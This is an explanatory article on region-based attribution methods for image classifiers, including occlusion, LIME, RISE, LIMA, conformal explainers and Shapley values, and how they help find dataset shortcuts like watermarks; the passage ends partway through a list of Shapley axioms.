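# Region-based attribution for image classifiers and the detection of dataset shortcuts

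## What are region attributions and dataset shortcuts?

Region-based attribution explains an image classifier's decisions by dividing an image into parts, such as patches, objects or areas of the body, and scoring how much each part contributed to the decision. One of its main uses is finding dataset shortcuts. These are cues, such as a watermark or a snowy background, that happen to appear with a label in the training images, and that a classifier can use instead of what it is supposed to recognise.

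### Class scores and attribution maps

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and they can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns the score $S_c$ of each class $c$ into a positive number, and these numbers sum to one over all classes:

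$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A photograph shows a horse in a meadow, with a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Classifiers have relied on such tags in practice. If a classifier with three classes gives the photograph scores of 7 for "horse", 4 for "cow" and 1 for "sheep", the softmax gives "horse" a probability of about 95%. That probability can rise because the horse score goes up or because the cow score goes down. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw scores to generate pictures typical of a class. The choice between scores and probabilities also matters for explanations, since a tag that only lowers the cow score raises the horse probability without changing the horse score.

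An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the model's output for one class. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function of the model, the image and the class. So the same photograph has one map for "horse" and another for "cow", and retraining the network changes both.

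### Pixels and regions

At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a pixel-level map of the horse picture contains 50,176 scores. It typically looks like speckle, with some on the horse's head, some along the fence and some on the letters of the tag, and the reader has to judge whether the speckle on the tag matters. A region-level map might have forty scores. If the tag happens to be its own region, one of those scores measures the tag's importance. If the region also includes the grass around the tag, the score applies to both together.

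An image can be divided into several kinds of region. A grid cell is one square of a regular grid laid over the image, regardless of what the image shows. A superpixel is a small group of adjacent pixels with similar colour that an algorithm finds automatically; a horse's flank might contain a dozen. A segment is any area outlined by a segmentation algorithm or a person. It is often larger than a superpixel and ideally covers a whole object. In medical images, an anatomical region is a body part, such as a lung or the heart in a chest X-ray, outlined by a doctor or by a network trained on doctors' outlines.

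Felzenszwalb's algorithm links neighbouring pixels in a network and merges two groups of pixels when the colour difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside each group. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from evenly spaced centres, assigns each pixel to a nearby centre of similar colour, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Neither algorithm uses the classifier, so the region borders follow colour and may not match the parts of the image that matter to the classifier's decision.

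There are two ways to score a region. Removal methods hide the region and measure how the output changes. Other methods compute a pixel-level map first, then pool the pixel scores within each region. XRAI does this with its own way of forming regions, and Gevaert and colleagues score a segment by the average attribution of its pixels. Averaging and summing can rank regions in opposite orders. Suppose the tag covers 600 pixels that score 0.01 each, and the sky covers 20,000 pixels that score 0.0005 each. The sky has the higher sum, 10 compared with 6, but the tag's average is twenty times higher.

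### Methods that score single pixels

Because pooled region scores inherit the faults of the pixel scores beneath them, it is worth knowing how the common pixel-level methods work.

The simplest attribution method is the input gradient. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues compute all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network and keep, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The result measures how sensitive the class score is to a slight change in that pixel.

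An input can contribute to a model's output even when small changes to that input have no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its derivative is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, although $x$ is responsible for all of it. Similarly, a copyright tag could be missing from a gradient map if it had already pushed the horse score onto a plateau.

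Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG). It needs a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, that stands for the absence of any signal. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual image $x$, as if the photograph were fading in from black, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ is the pixel (strictly, one colour value of it) and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The gradient $g_i(\alpha)$ is the derivative of $F$, the classifier's output for the class, with respect to pixel $i$, taken at the blended image $(1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$. In the one-input example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. In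 practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral.

The scores also satisfy completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The pixel scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The scores of the tag's pixels therefore sum to the tag's share of this difference in the horse output, and the shares of all regions sum to the full difference. But completeness fixes only the total. The split among the pixels depends on the baseline and on the path, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Because each score contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, every black pixel scores exactly zero with a black baseline, whatever the network does with it. If the tag has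 white letters on a black strip, only the letters can receive nonzero scores.

SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person, and the derivatives swung widely. A gradient at a single point may therefore be mostly accident. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps $M_c$ for class $c$:

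$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Adding noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and averaging more than about 50 copies changed little. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found theirs more coherent than those from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A coherent map is not necessarily faithful, meaning it may not reflect what the classifier uses.

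Guided Backprop, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at every ReLU unit that was off for the image. Guided Backprop also discards negative gradients at the units that were on, so only positive influence gets through. The resulting map is crisp but looks much the same for every class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) obtained nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals. Sarpong and Commey also cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps still looked similar after random numbers replaced the network's learned weights. A bright copyright tag in a Guided Backprop map is therefore weak evidence that the "horse" prediction depends on the tag.

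Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sends shares of the score backwards instead of derivatives. The horse score is the relevance of the output unit. Layer by layer, the method divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit among the units $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ (activation times weight):

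$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The relevances in each layer sum to the score, and each pixel in the input layer has a positive or negative share of it. The shares become very large when the denominator is close to zero, so practical versions add a small constant to it or use different rules in different layers.

Sources disagree about whether LRP's scores depend only on the function a network computes or also on how the network implements it. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that return the same output for every input and showed that LRP assigns different scores to their inputs. Sarpong and Commey list the standard LRP rules as independent of the implementation, but only for certain families of architecture, and the counterexample rules out any broader claim.

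### Grad-CAM, between pixels and regions

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each cell records how strongly some pattern is present in that part of the image. Grad-CAM works on the last such stack. It averages the derivative of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, forms the weighted sum of the maps, and sets negative values to zero:

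$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In VGG, one of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid measures 14 by 14. On a 224-pixel image, each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square, although its value also depends on pixels well outside that square. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, producing a smooth heat map with a colour for every pixel, all interpolated from only 196 values.

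Grad-CAM uses gradients, like the pixel methods, but it scores patches. The network's architecture determines the patches, which are the same for every photograph, whereas superpixels depend on the image's content. A tag 60 pixels wide and 12 high would fall into four or five patches along with some grass, and the map could highlight that corner without separating the lettering from the grass behind it. Grad-CAM's scores also do not sum to the network's output, so they cannot be read as shares of it.

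### Shortcuts, spurious correlations, artefacts and confounders

Suppose one photographer supplied many of the horse pictures in a dataset and stamped a tag on each. The tag is an artefact, a trace of how someone collected or processed the images. Artefacts can be invisible, like the texture a particular scanner leaves. They are harmless as long as they appear equally often in every class.

The link between tag and label is a spurious correlation because it holds in the dataset but need not hold elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it connects the label with a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations come from sampling, like the tag, and others exist in the world, like waterbirds on water. People decide which features are relevant. If the task were to recognise habitats,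 the water would be the right cue and the bird would be the spurious one.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, also require that the spurious attribute not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects that condition, with good reason. If the tag appeared on every horse picture and no others, it would predict the label perfectly but still have nothing to do with horses.

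A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it. Two networks trained on the same tagged pictures can rely on different features, one on the tag and the other on the animal, so inspecting the dataset alone cannot show whether a model uses a shortcut.

The most confusing term is "confounder". In causal analysis, it means a common cause of two things. In the example, the confounder is the photographer, whose habits put both the horse and the tag into the picture, but many machine-learning papers use the word for the tag. "Shortcut" or "spurious cue" is a clearer name for the tag.

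### Why a good test result can hide a shortcut

Developers normally shuffle their images, keep some out of training and measure accuracy on those, so the training and test sets come from the same source and share its quirks. Suppose the test set has 1,000 horse pictures, 200 of them with the tag, and a network recognises 80% of horses by shape, or 800 pictures. If it also answers "horse" whenever it detects the tag, it gets all 200 tagged pictures right and 640 of the other 800, for a total of 840. As long as no other class carries the tag, the shortcut improves the test result, and a developer who sees only the 84% cannot tell that four of those points came from the tag.

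*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. All three work on a test set with the same layout, and the network did very well on one. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined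 that with how common pneumonia was there.

Collecting more images from the same source does not help, because the new images have the same quirk. Images from a different source help only if they break the correlation between the cue and the label, and someone must already suspect the cue to break it on purpose. Attribution maps are attractive because people can use them without suspecting a particular cue beforehand. A person can see a high score on the copyright tag and decide whether the tag should affect whether an image is classified as a horse.

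### What the search requires of a method

For this to work, a method has to mark the cues the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues call a minimal version of this requirement Sensitivity(a): if an image and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test, as the plateau example showed. Integrated Gradients pass, but the condition is weak. A tag with a tiny score among thousands of larger ones satisfies it, even though a person looking at the map will miss the tag.

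The method also has to leave unmarked the cues that the model ignores, or people will waste time investigating harmless tags. The matching condition, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature on which the output does not depend at all. It does not cover a tag that affects the output very slightly, which may well happen in a network with millions of weights. White letters on a dark background differ strongly from a black baseline, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by that difference, so a trivial dependence on the tag can produce a conspicuous mark. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that when a method multiplies its map by the image, a black and white edge in the photograph can appear in the map even where the underlying gradients have no edge.

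## How does hiding regions of an image reveal what a classifier uses?

A removal method hides part of an image, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. If the horse score falls from 7 to 4 when a grey patch covers the copyright tag, the tag contributed three points, unless the patch itself disturbed the classifier. If the score stays at 7, the tag was not necessary for that score on this photograph. The method works on any classifier that returns a score, because it does not require access to gradients or weights.

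The effect of hiding a region is hard to interpret because it depends on which other regions are still visible. The methods below differ mainly in which combinations of regions they hide and how they turn the results into an explanation.

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest removal method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the face was covered but a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

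In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to hiding the wheel. So a network can detect text without basing its decision on it, and occlusion can show when this happens. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network did locate objects, although the three photographs they displayed provide little support for a general claim.

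Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps by covering parts of an image with squares 10 to 90 pixels wide and recording the change in the raw class score. They preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some areas raised the "tiger cat" score, which makes the removal scores for those areas negative. This may be because they contained evidence for another class.

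Occluding one region at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. Suppose the horse picture has the tag in two corners, and the horse score is 7 with both tags, 7 with either one and 3 with neither. Hiding either tag alone doesn't change the score, so each gets an attribution of zero, although hiding both lowers the score by four points. A method has to hide several regions at once to detect such cues.

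### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides random combinations of regions and uses regression to estimate what each region contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text as well as images. The image software departs from their description in several details, which Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) document in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

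LIME first divides the image $x$ into $d$ superpixels. A mask $z'$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, with 1 for a visible superpixel and 0 for a hidden one. The software draws 1,000 masks by default, hiding each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. The original paper fills hidden superpixels with grey, while the software fills each one with its own mean colour. For each masked image $z$, the classifier returns $f(z)$, its probability for the class in question.

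Samples that resemble the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each one with an exponential kernel,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The software measures the cosine distance between the mask and the list of ones, which depends only on the fraction $t$ of superpixels hidden. The weight becomes

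$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

An image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with all hidden gets 0.0003.

The last step fits a linear model $g(z') = w\cdot z'$ to the classifier's answers by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,$$

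with at most $K$ nonzero weights, since nobody can take in a hundred of them. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly is intractable, so a standard selection procedure, the Lasso, picks them and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The software by default uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks the weights slightly but drops none, and users usually highlight the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. A large positive weight means that the class probability tended to be higher when the superpixel was visible.

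This sampling is only loosely "local". When a coin toss decides whether to hide each of 100 superpixels, about 96% of samples hide between 40 and 60 of them, and practically none hide fewer than 10. The kernel therefore has almost no nearby samples to favour, and nearly all weights lie between 0.34 and 0.67. As a result, the fitted model describes how the classifier behaves on images with about half their superpixels hidden. The original paper's sampling scheme also draws the number of visible superpixels at random, so it produces more images that are nearly complete.

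### Three regions, eight masks

An invented example shows how occlusion and LIME can disagree about the same classifier. Its setting comes from an experiment on wolves and huskies by Ribeiro and colleagues. A photograph of a wolf has three regions: the animal (A), the snow (S) and the rest (R). Three regions allow only eight masks, so we can try them all.

| Visible regions | none | A | S | R | A, S | A, R | S, R | all |
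|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Occlusion compares the score for the full image with the scores under the three masks that each hide one region. Hiding the animal lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. Hiding the snow lowers it by 0.7, and hiding the rest lowers it by 0.3. The three drops add up to 1.5, which is more than the full image's score of 0.9.

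We can fit a linear model with an intercept to all eight masks, weighting them equally. Because the masks are balanced, each region's coefficient is the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. This gives 0.475 − 0.2 = 0.275 for the animal, 0.475 for the snow and 0.075 for the rest.

The gap comes from an interaction. Writing $a$, $s$ and $r$ for 1 when a region is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the whole table follows from

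$$f = 0.2\,a + 0.4\,s + 0.3\,a\,s\,r.$$

The animal contributes 0.2 by itself and the snow 0.4, and a bonus of 0.3 appears only when all three regions are visible. Hiding any one region from the full image removes the bonus, so occlusion attributes the full 0.3 to each region and counts it three times. The linear fit gives each region a quarter of the bonus, 0.075, because the bonus appears in only one of the four masks where that region is visible.

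Both sets of numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much the classifier's score drops when a region is hidden from the full image, while the unweighted fit measures how much the region adds to the score on average across all combinations of regions. The width of LIME's kernel determines where its fit falls between the two. As the kernel narrows, only the full image and the masks with one hidden region still affect the fit, which then reproduces occlusion. As the kernel widens, the fit approaches the unweighted one. LIME's default width gives values in between.

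| Method | A | S | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Linear fit, default LIME kernel | 0.364 | 0.564 | 0.164 | 1.092 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.825 |

All three rank the snow first, which is what someone looking for a shortcut needs to know. They differ on the rest of the picture, which looks fairly important in one row and almost irrelevant in another. None of the three sums equals 0.9. Shapley values divide the bonus so that the total is 0.9.

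The linear model also fits imperfectly. With equal weights, it predicts 0.75 for the full image, while the classifier returns 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user.

### What LIME's weights converge to

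Because the masks are random, two runs of LIME on one photograph give somewhat different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights settle down as the number of samples $n$ grows. Their theorem assumes that the classifier's output is bounded by some constant $M$, which holds for any probability, and that the regression has no shrinkage term. There is then a fixed vector of weights $\beta$ such that the fitted weights lie within $\epsilon$ of it with probability at least $1-\eta$, provided that, up to a constant factor,

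$$n \;\gtrsim\; \max(M,M^2)\,\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

The theorem proves that a limit exists, but it doesn't help in deciding how many samples to draw. At the default $\nu = 0.25$, the exponential factor alone is about $6\times 10^{27}$, and 100 superpixels contribute another factor of $10^{14}$. Garreau and Mardaoui concede that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. In their experiments with handwritten digits, 1,000 samples with the software's usual shrinkage gave weights close to those predicted, so the bound is probably very pessimistic.

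They also derived a formula for the limit. For a very wide kernel it reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb E[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb E[f]\big),$$

twice the difference between the average output with superpixel $j$ visible and the average over all masks. In the wolf example the overall average is 0.3375, and $2(0.475-0.3375)$ is again 0.275 for the animal.

The limit is linear in the classifier, so if $f$ is a sum of several functions, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs, and each function can be studied separately. One example is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, and hidden superpixels turn black, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. The bonus in the wolf example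 behaves like a shape spread over three regions, which is why the factor there was one quarter.

This can understate the effect of a shortcut. Suppose a classifier responds only to the complete copyright tag, and the segmentation algorithm has cut the tag into four superpixels. Each superpixel gets a weight of an eighth of the tag's true effect, so the four weights add up to only half of it. The same happens if just a sliver of the tag falls into a neighbouring superpixel.

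For a linear classifier with pixel weights $\lambda_u$, the limit does not depend on the kernel at all:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{superpixel } j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $\xi_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement value. If the two are equal, the pixel contributes nothing. A patch of even, white snow looks almost the same after LIME has replaced it with its mean colour, so it can get a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on snow.

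The sum resembles Integrated Gradients pooled over a superpixel, with the replacement image as the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how closely the two methods agree by comparing their five top-ranked superpixels on 1,000 images per model. The Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, 0.71 for a twelve-layer one, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks on ordinary photographs. An index of 0.35 means that the methods share two or three of their top five superpixels, while chance would give about 0.05. So the methods are related but not interchangeable for modern networks, and the connection does not hold for models without useful gradients, such as random forests.

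### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that LIME's superpixels may not match the regions that matter. Their method, randomized input sampling for explanation, uses no segmentation. It draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it, so that hidden areas fade to black. The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the masks $M$ in which it is visible:

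$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb E\big[f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the description as an average over visible pixels is exact only if one ignores the enlargement, which gives many pixels mask values between 0 and 1. The method uses a coarse grid because switching pixels on and off independently would create far too many possible masks, and because tiny scattered changes can make a classifier's output change sharply.

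RISE and LIME are more similar than they look. If RISE used the three regions of the wolf example and showed each with probability one half, it would score the animal 0.475, the snow 0.575 and the rest 0.375. Subtracting the overall average of 0.3375 from each score and doubling gives the equal-weight LIME numbers. But a region with no effect would score 0.3375 in RISE, not zero, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

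The maps can explain mistakes as well as correct answers. Petsiuk and colleagues examined a case where a network found a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The "cow" map was concentrated on the one black sheep, and they suggested that the network made the mistake because its training data contained few black sheep.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) returned to superpixels in *Dual-Channel Reliable Breast Ultrasound Image Classification*. They reasoned that square cells cut lesions into pieces, so they had RISE hide and reveal superpixels instead. Their examples look plausible, but the scores still contain RISE's sampling noise. The formula divides by the total number of masks, not by how often each region was visible, so a region that happens to be revealed more often gets a higher score.

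### Searching for a small set that suffices

Averaging over random masks blurs effects that depend on a particular combination of regions. A search method instead looks for a small set of regions that is enough to produce the classifier's output, and the result depends heavily on what "enough" means. In the wolf example, the animal and snow together score 0.6, which would be enough if any score above 0.5 counted as "wolf". If the set had to score at least 0.81, which is 90% of the original score, only the complete image would be enough.

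Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, put all the regions in order, so that a user can stop after any number of them. Their method, LIMA, usually starts from 49 superpixels and rates a set of regions $V$ with a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal F(V) = 20\,s_{\text{cons}} + 5\,s_{\text{colla}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{conf}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{eff}}.$$

The consistency term $s_{\text{cons}}$ is high when an image showing only $V$ has internal features that match the target class. The collaboration term $s_{\text{colla}}$ is high when the features of the image without $V$ no longer match that class. The confidence term is high when the output concentrates on few classes, and the effectiveness term is high when the members of the set differ from one another. With these coefficients, the first two terms have the most influence on the total score. They require the feature vector the network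 computes before its final layer, so the method needs more access to the model than LIME or RISE, although Chen and colleagues call it black-box.

There are $2^{49}$ possible sets, so LIMA searches greedily. In each round, it tries adding each remaining region to the current set, computes $\mathcal F$, and keeps the region that gives the highest value. It also builds the ranking from the bottom. From the eight candidates with the lowest values in that round, it picks the one that raises $\mathcal F$ least when added to the regions already at the bottom. The two lists grow until every region is ranked. This takes 805 evaluations of $\mathcal F$, compared with 1,225 for an ordinary greedy ranking.

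Greedy searches have a quality guarantee for some submodular objectives, in which a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. The wolf score is not submodular, because the rest of the picture adds nothing to the animal or the snow alone but adds 0.3 to both together. Chen and colleagues expect such combinations in real networks, so they claim no guarantee. A greedy search can miss a pair of regions that matter only together, because neither raises the score on its own.

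Two tests from Petsiuk and colleagues compare LIMA with other attribution methods. Deletion blacks out the image region by region, starting with the top-ranked, and averages the class probability along the way, so a lower score is better. Insertion reveals the regions in the same order, and a higher score is better. On 5,000 correctly classified photographs, with the image-and-text model CLIP, LIMA scored 0.744 on insertion against 0.535 for RISE, and 0.093 on deletion against 0.162. On a standard ResNet-101, LIMA again had the best insertion score, 0.654 against 0.492 for RISE, but Integrated Gradients did slightly better on deletion, 0.052 against 0.057.

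These numbers favour LIMA partly because its objective is very nearly what insertion and deletion measure. The consistency term rewards regions that restore the class when revealed, and the collaboration term rewards regions whose removal destroys it. The results therefore show that the search optimises its objective, but they are weaker evidence that its ranking is more faithful in some other sense. The two-ended search is faster but can lower the insertion score. On ImageBind, another large model, LIMA scored 0.746 in 20 seconds, while an ordinary greedy ranking scored 0.810 in 32 seconds.

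The search can also look for regions that would correct an error. For photographs that CLIP had misclassified, Chen and colleagues searched for regions supporting the true class. When they revealed at most a quarter of the image, the probability of that class peaked at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.27 when RISE chose the regions. Any of the regions left hidden may have misled the model, though Chen and colleagues do not call them the cause.

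A small sufficient set can miss a shortcut. If the horse alone and the tag alone are each enough for the classifier to answer "horse", the set may contain only one of them. In one photograph of a chameleon with a watermark, another removal method highlighted the watermark, while LIMA found a region from which ImageBind recognised the chameleon. Chen and colleagues treat highlighting the watermark as an error by the other method, but the model may also use the watermark even if the animal alone is enough.

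### Conformal explainers

In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) decide how many regions a sufficient set should contain using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Their method works with attribution maps from any existing explainer and needs no examples of correct explanations.

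In the superpixel version, a cut-off $\tau$ on the pixel scores selects every superpixel in which at least $\rho$ pixels score $\tau$ or more. The method blanks out everything else and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class. For each image $i$ in a calibration set, it records $\sigma_i$, the highest cut-off at which the prediction stays the same. It then sets a common cut-off $\sigma_\epsilon$ so that about a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the calibration images have $\sigma_i \ge \sigma_\epsilon$. For 95% confidence, $\sigma_\epsilon$ is about the fifth percentile of the $\sigma_i$ values. To select superpixels in a new image, the method needs only the image's attribution map and $\sigma_\epsilon$.

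The theorem states that if the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of leaving out a region needed to preserve the predicted class is at most $\epsilon$. This probability is an average over images, so it does not guarantee 95% reliability for any particular photograph. The theorem also does not cover images from a new hospital or camera, where people most want to know about shortcuts.

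In practice, with FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, the superpixel version preserved between 90.5% and 97% of predictions across six datasets, falling below the nominal 95% on four of them. Selecting single pixels did worse, with a low of 84.8%. A likely reason is that the theorem limits missing regions but not harmful extra ones. The common cut-off is usually lower than an image's own $\sigma_i$, so it admits more regions, some of which may favour another class.

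A set of regions can also meet a guarantee of sufficiency unhelpfully, by including nearly the whole image. At 95% confidence, the FastSHAP sets covered on average 24% of the image on a dataset of ten animals, but 95% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. With the slower Kernel SHAP, the sets covered about 95% or more on every dataset. A large set is therefore a useful warning, because an explainer that ranks regions badly has to include almost the whole image to keep the prediction.

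### Queries, and cues that no region contains

Treating the classifier as a black box requires running it many times. Occlusion needs one run per region or position, plus one for the original image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about ten minutes per image with the Inception network. Modern hardware has made this much faster, as measurements by Chen and colleagues on a ResNet-101 show.

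| Method | Runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80 forward, 80 backward | 0.6 |
| RISE | 500 forward | 0.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 forward | 2.2 |
| LIMA, 49 regions | 1,660 forward | 5.0 |

However, on LanguageBind, a larger model, the same number of runs took RISE 67 seconds and LIMA 199. Finer regions also take longer. Using 100 superpixels instead of 49 raised LIMA's time on ImageBind from 20 to 158 seconds. RISE users often draw far more than 500 masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 per image, with RISE as a control because it works the same way on every architecture. Conformal explainers do most of their computation during calibration, because every calibration image needs an attribution map and up to 99 trial cut-offs.

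More queries do not help if the cue is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels can explain. Hiding one superpixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the prediction changes almost not at all. If LIME fills hidden superpixels with their mean colour, even a completely hidden image keeps its sepia tone. Grey fill would remove some of the tone with each superpixel, but it would spread the weights over the whole photograph, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model uses everything in the picture. The texture that a scanner leaves across an entire X-ray poses the same problem.

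## How are Shapley values computed for regions?

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For an image, the members are the regions and the earnings are the classifier's output. If the regions of a fully hidden image appear one at a time, each region gets credit for the change in output when it appears. That change depends on which regions are already visible, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

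The three regions of the wolf photograph from the previous section can be added in six orders. The animal comes first or second in four of them and adds 0.2 to the "wolf" score each time. In the other two it comes third and adds 0.5, because its addition makes all three regions visible and so brings in the bonus. Its average is $(4\times 0.2 + 2\times 0.5)/6 = 0.3$. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the snow and 0.1 for the rest of the picture. The three values add up to 0.9, the score of the full image, and each includes a third of the bonus.

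Many orders have the same regions in front of region $i$, so a formula can treat them together:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(d-|C|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ regions, and $v(C)$ is the classifier's output when only the regions in $C$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $C$ appear before $i$.

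### What the axioms demand

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the fully hidden one, like completeness in Integrated Gradients.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each region's score is the sum of its scores for those two.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same score.
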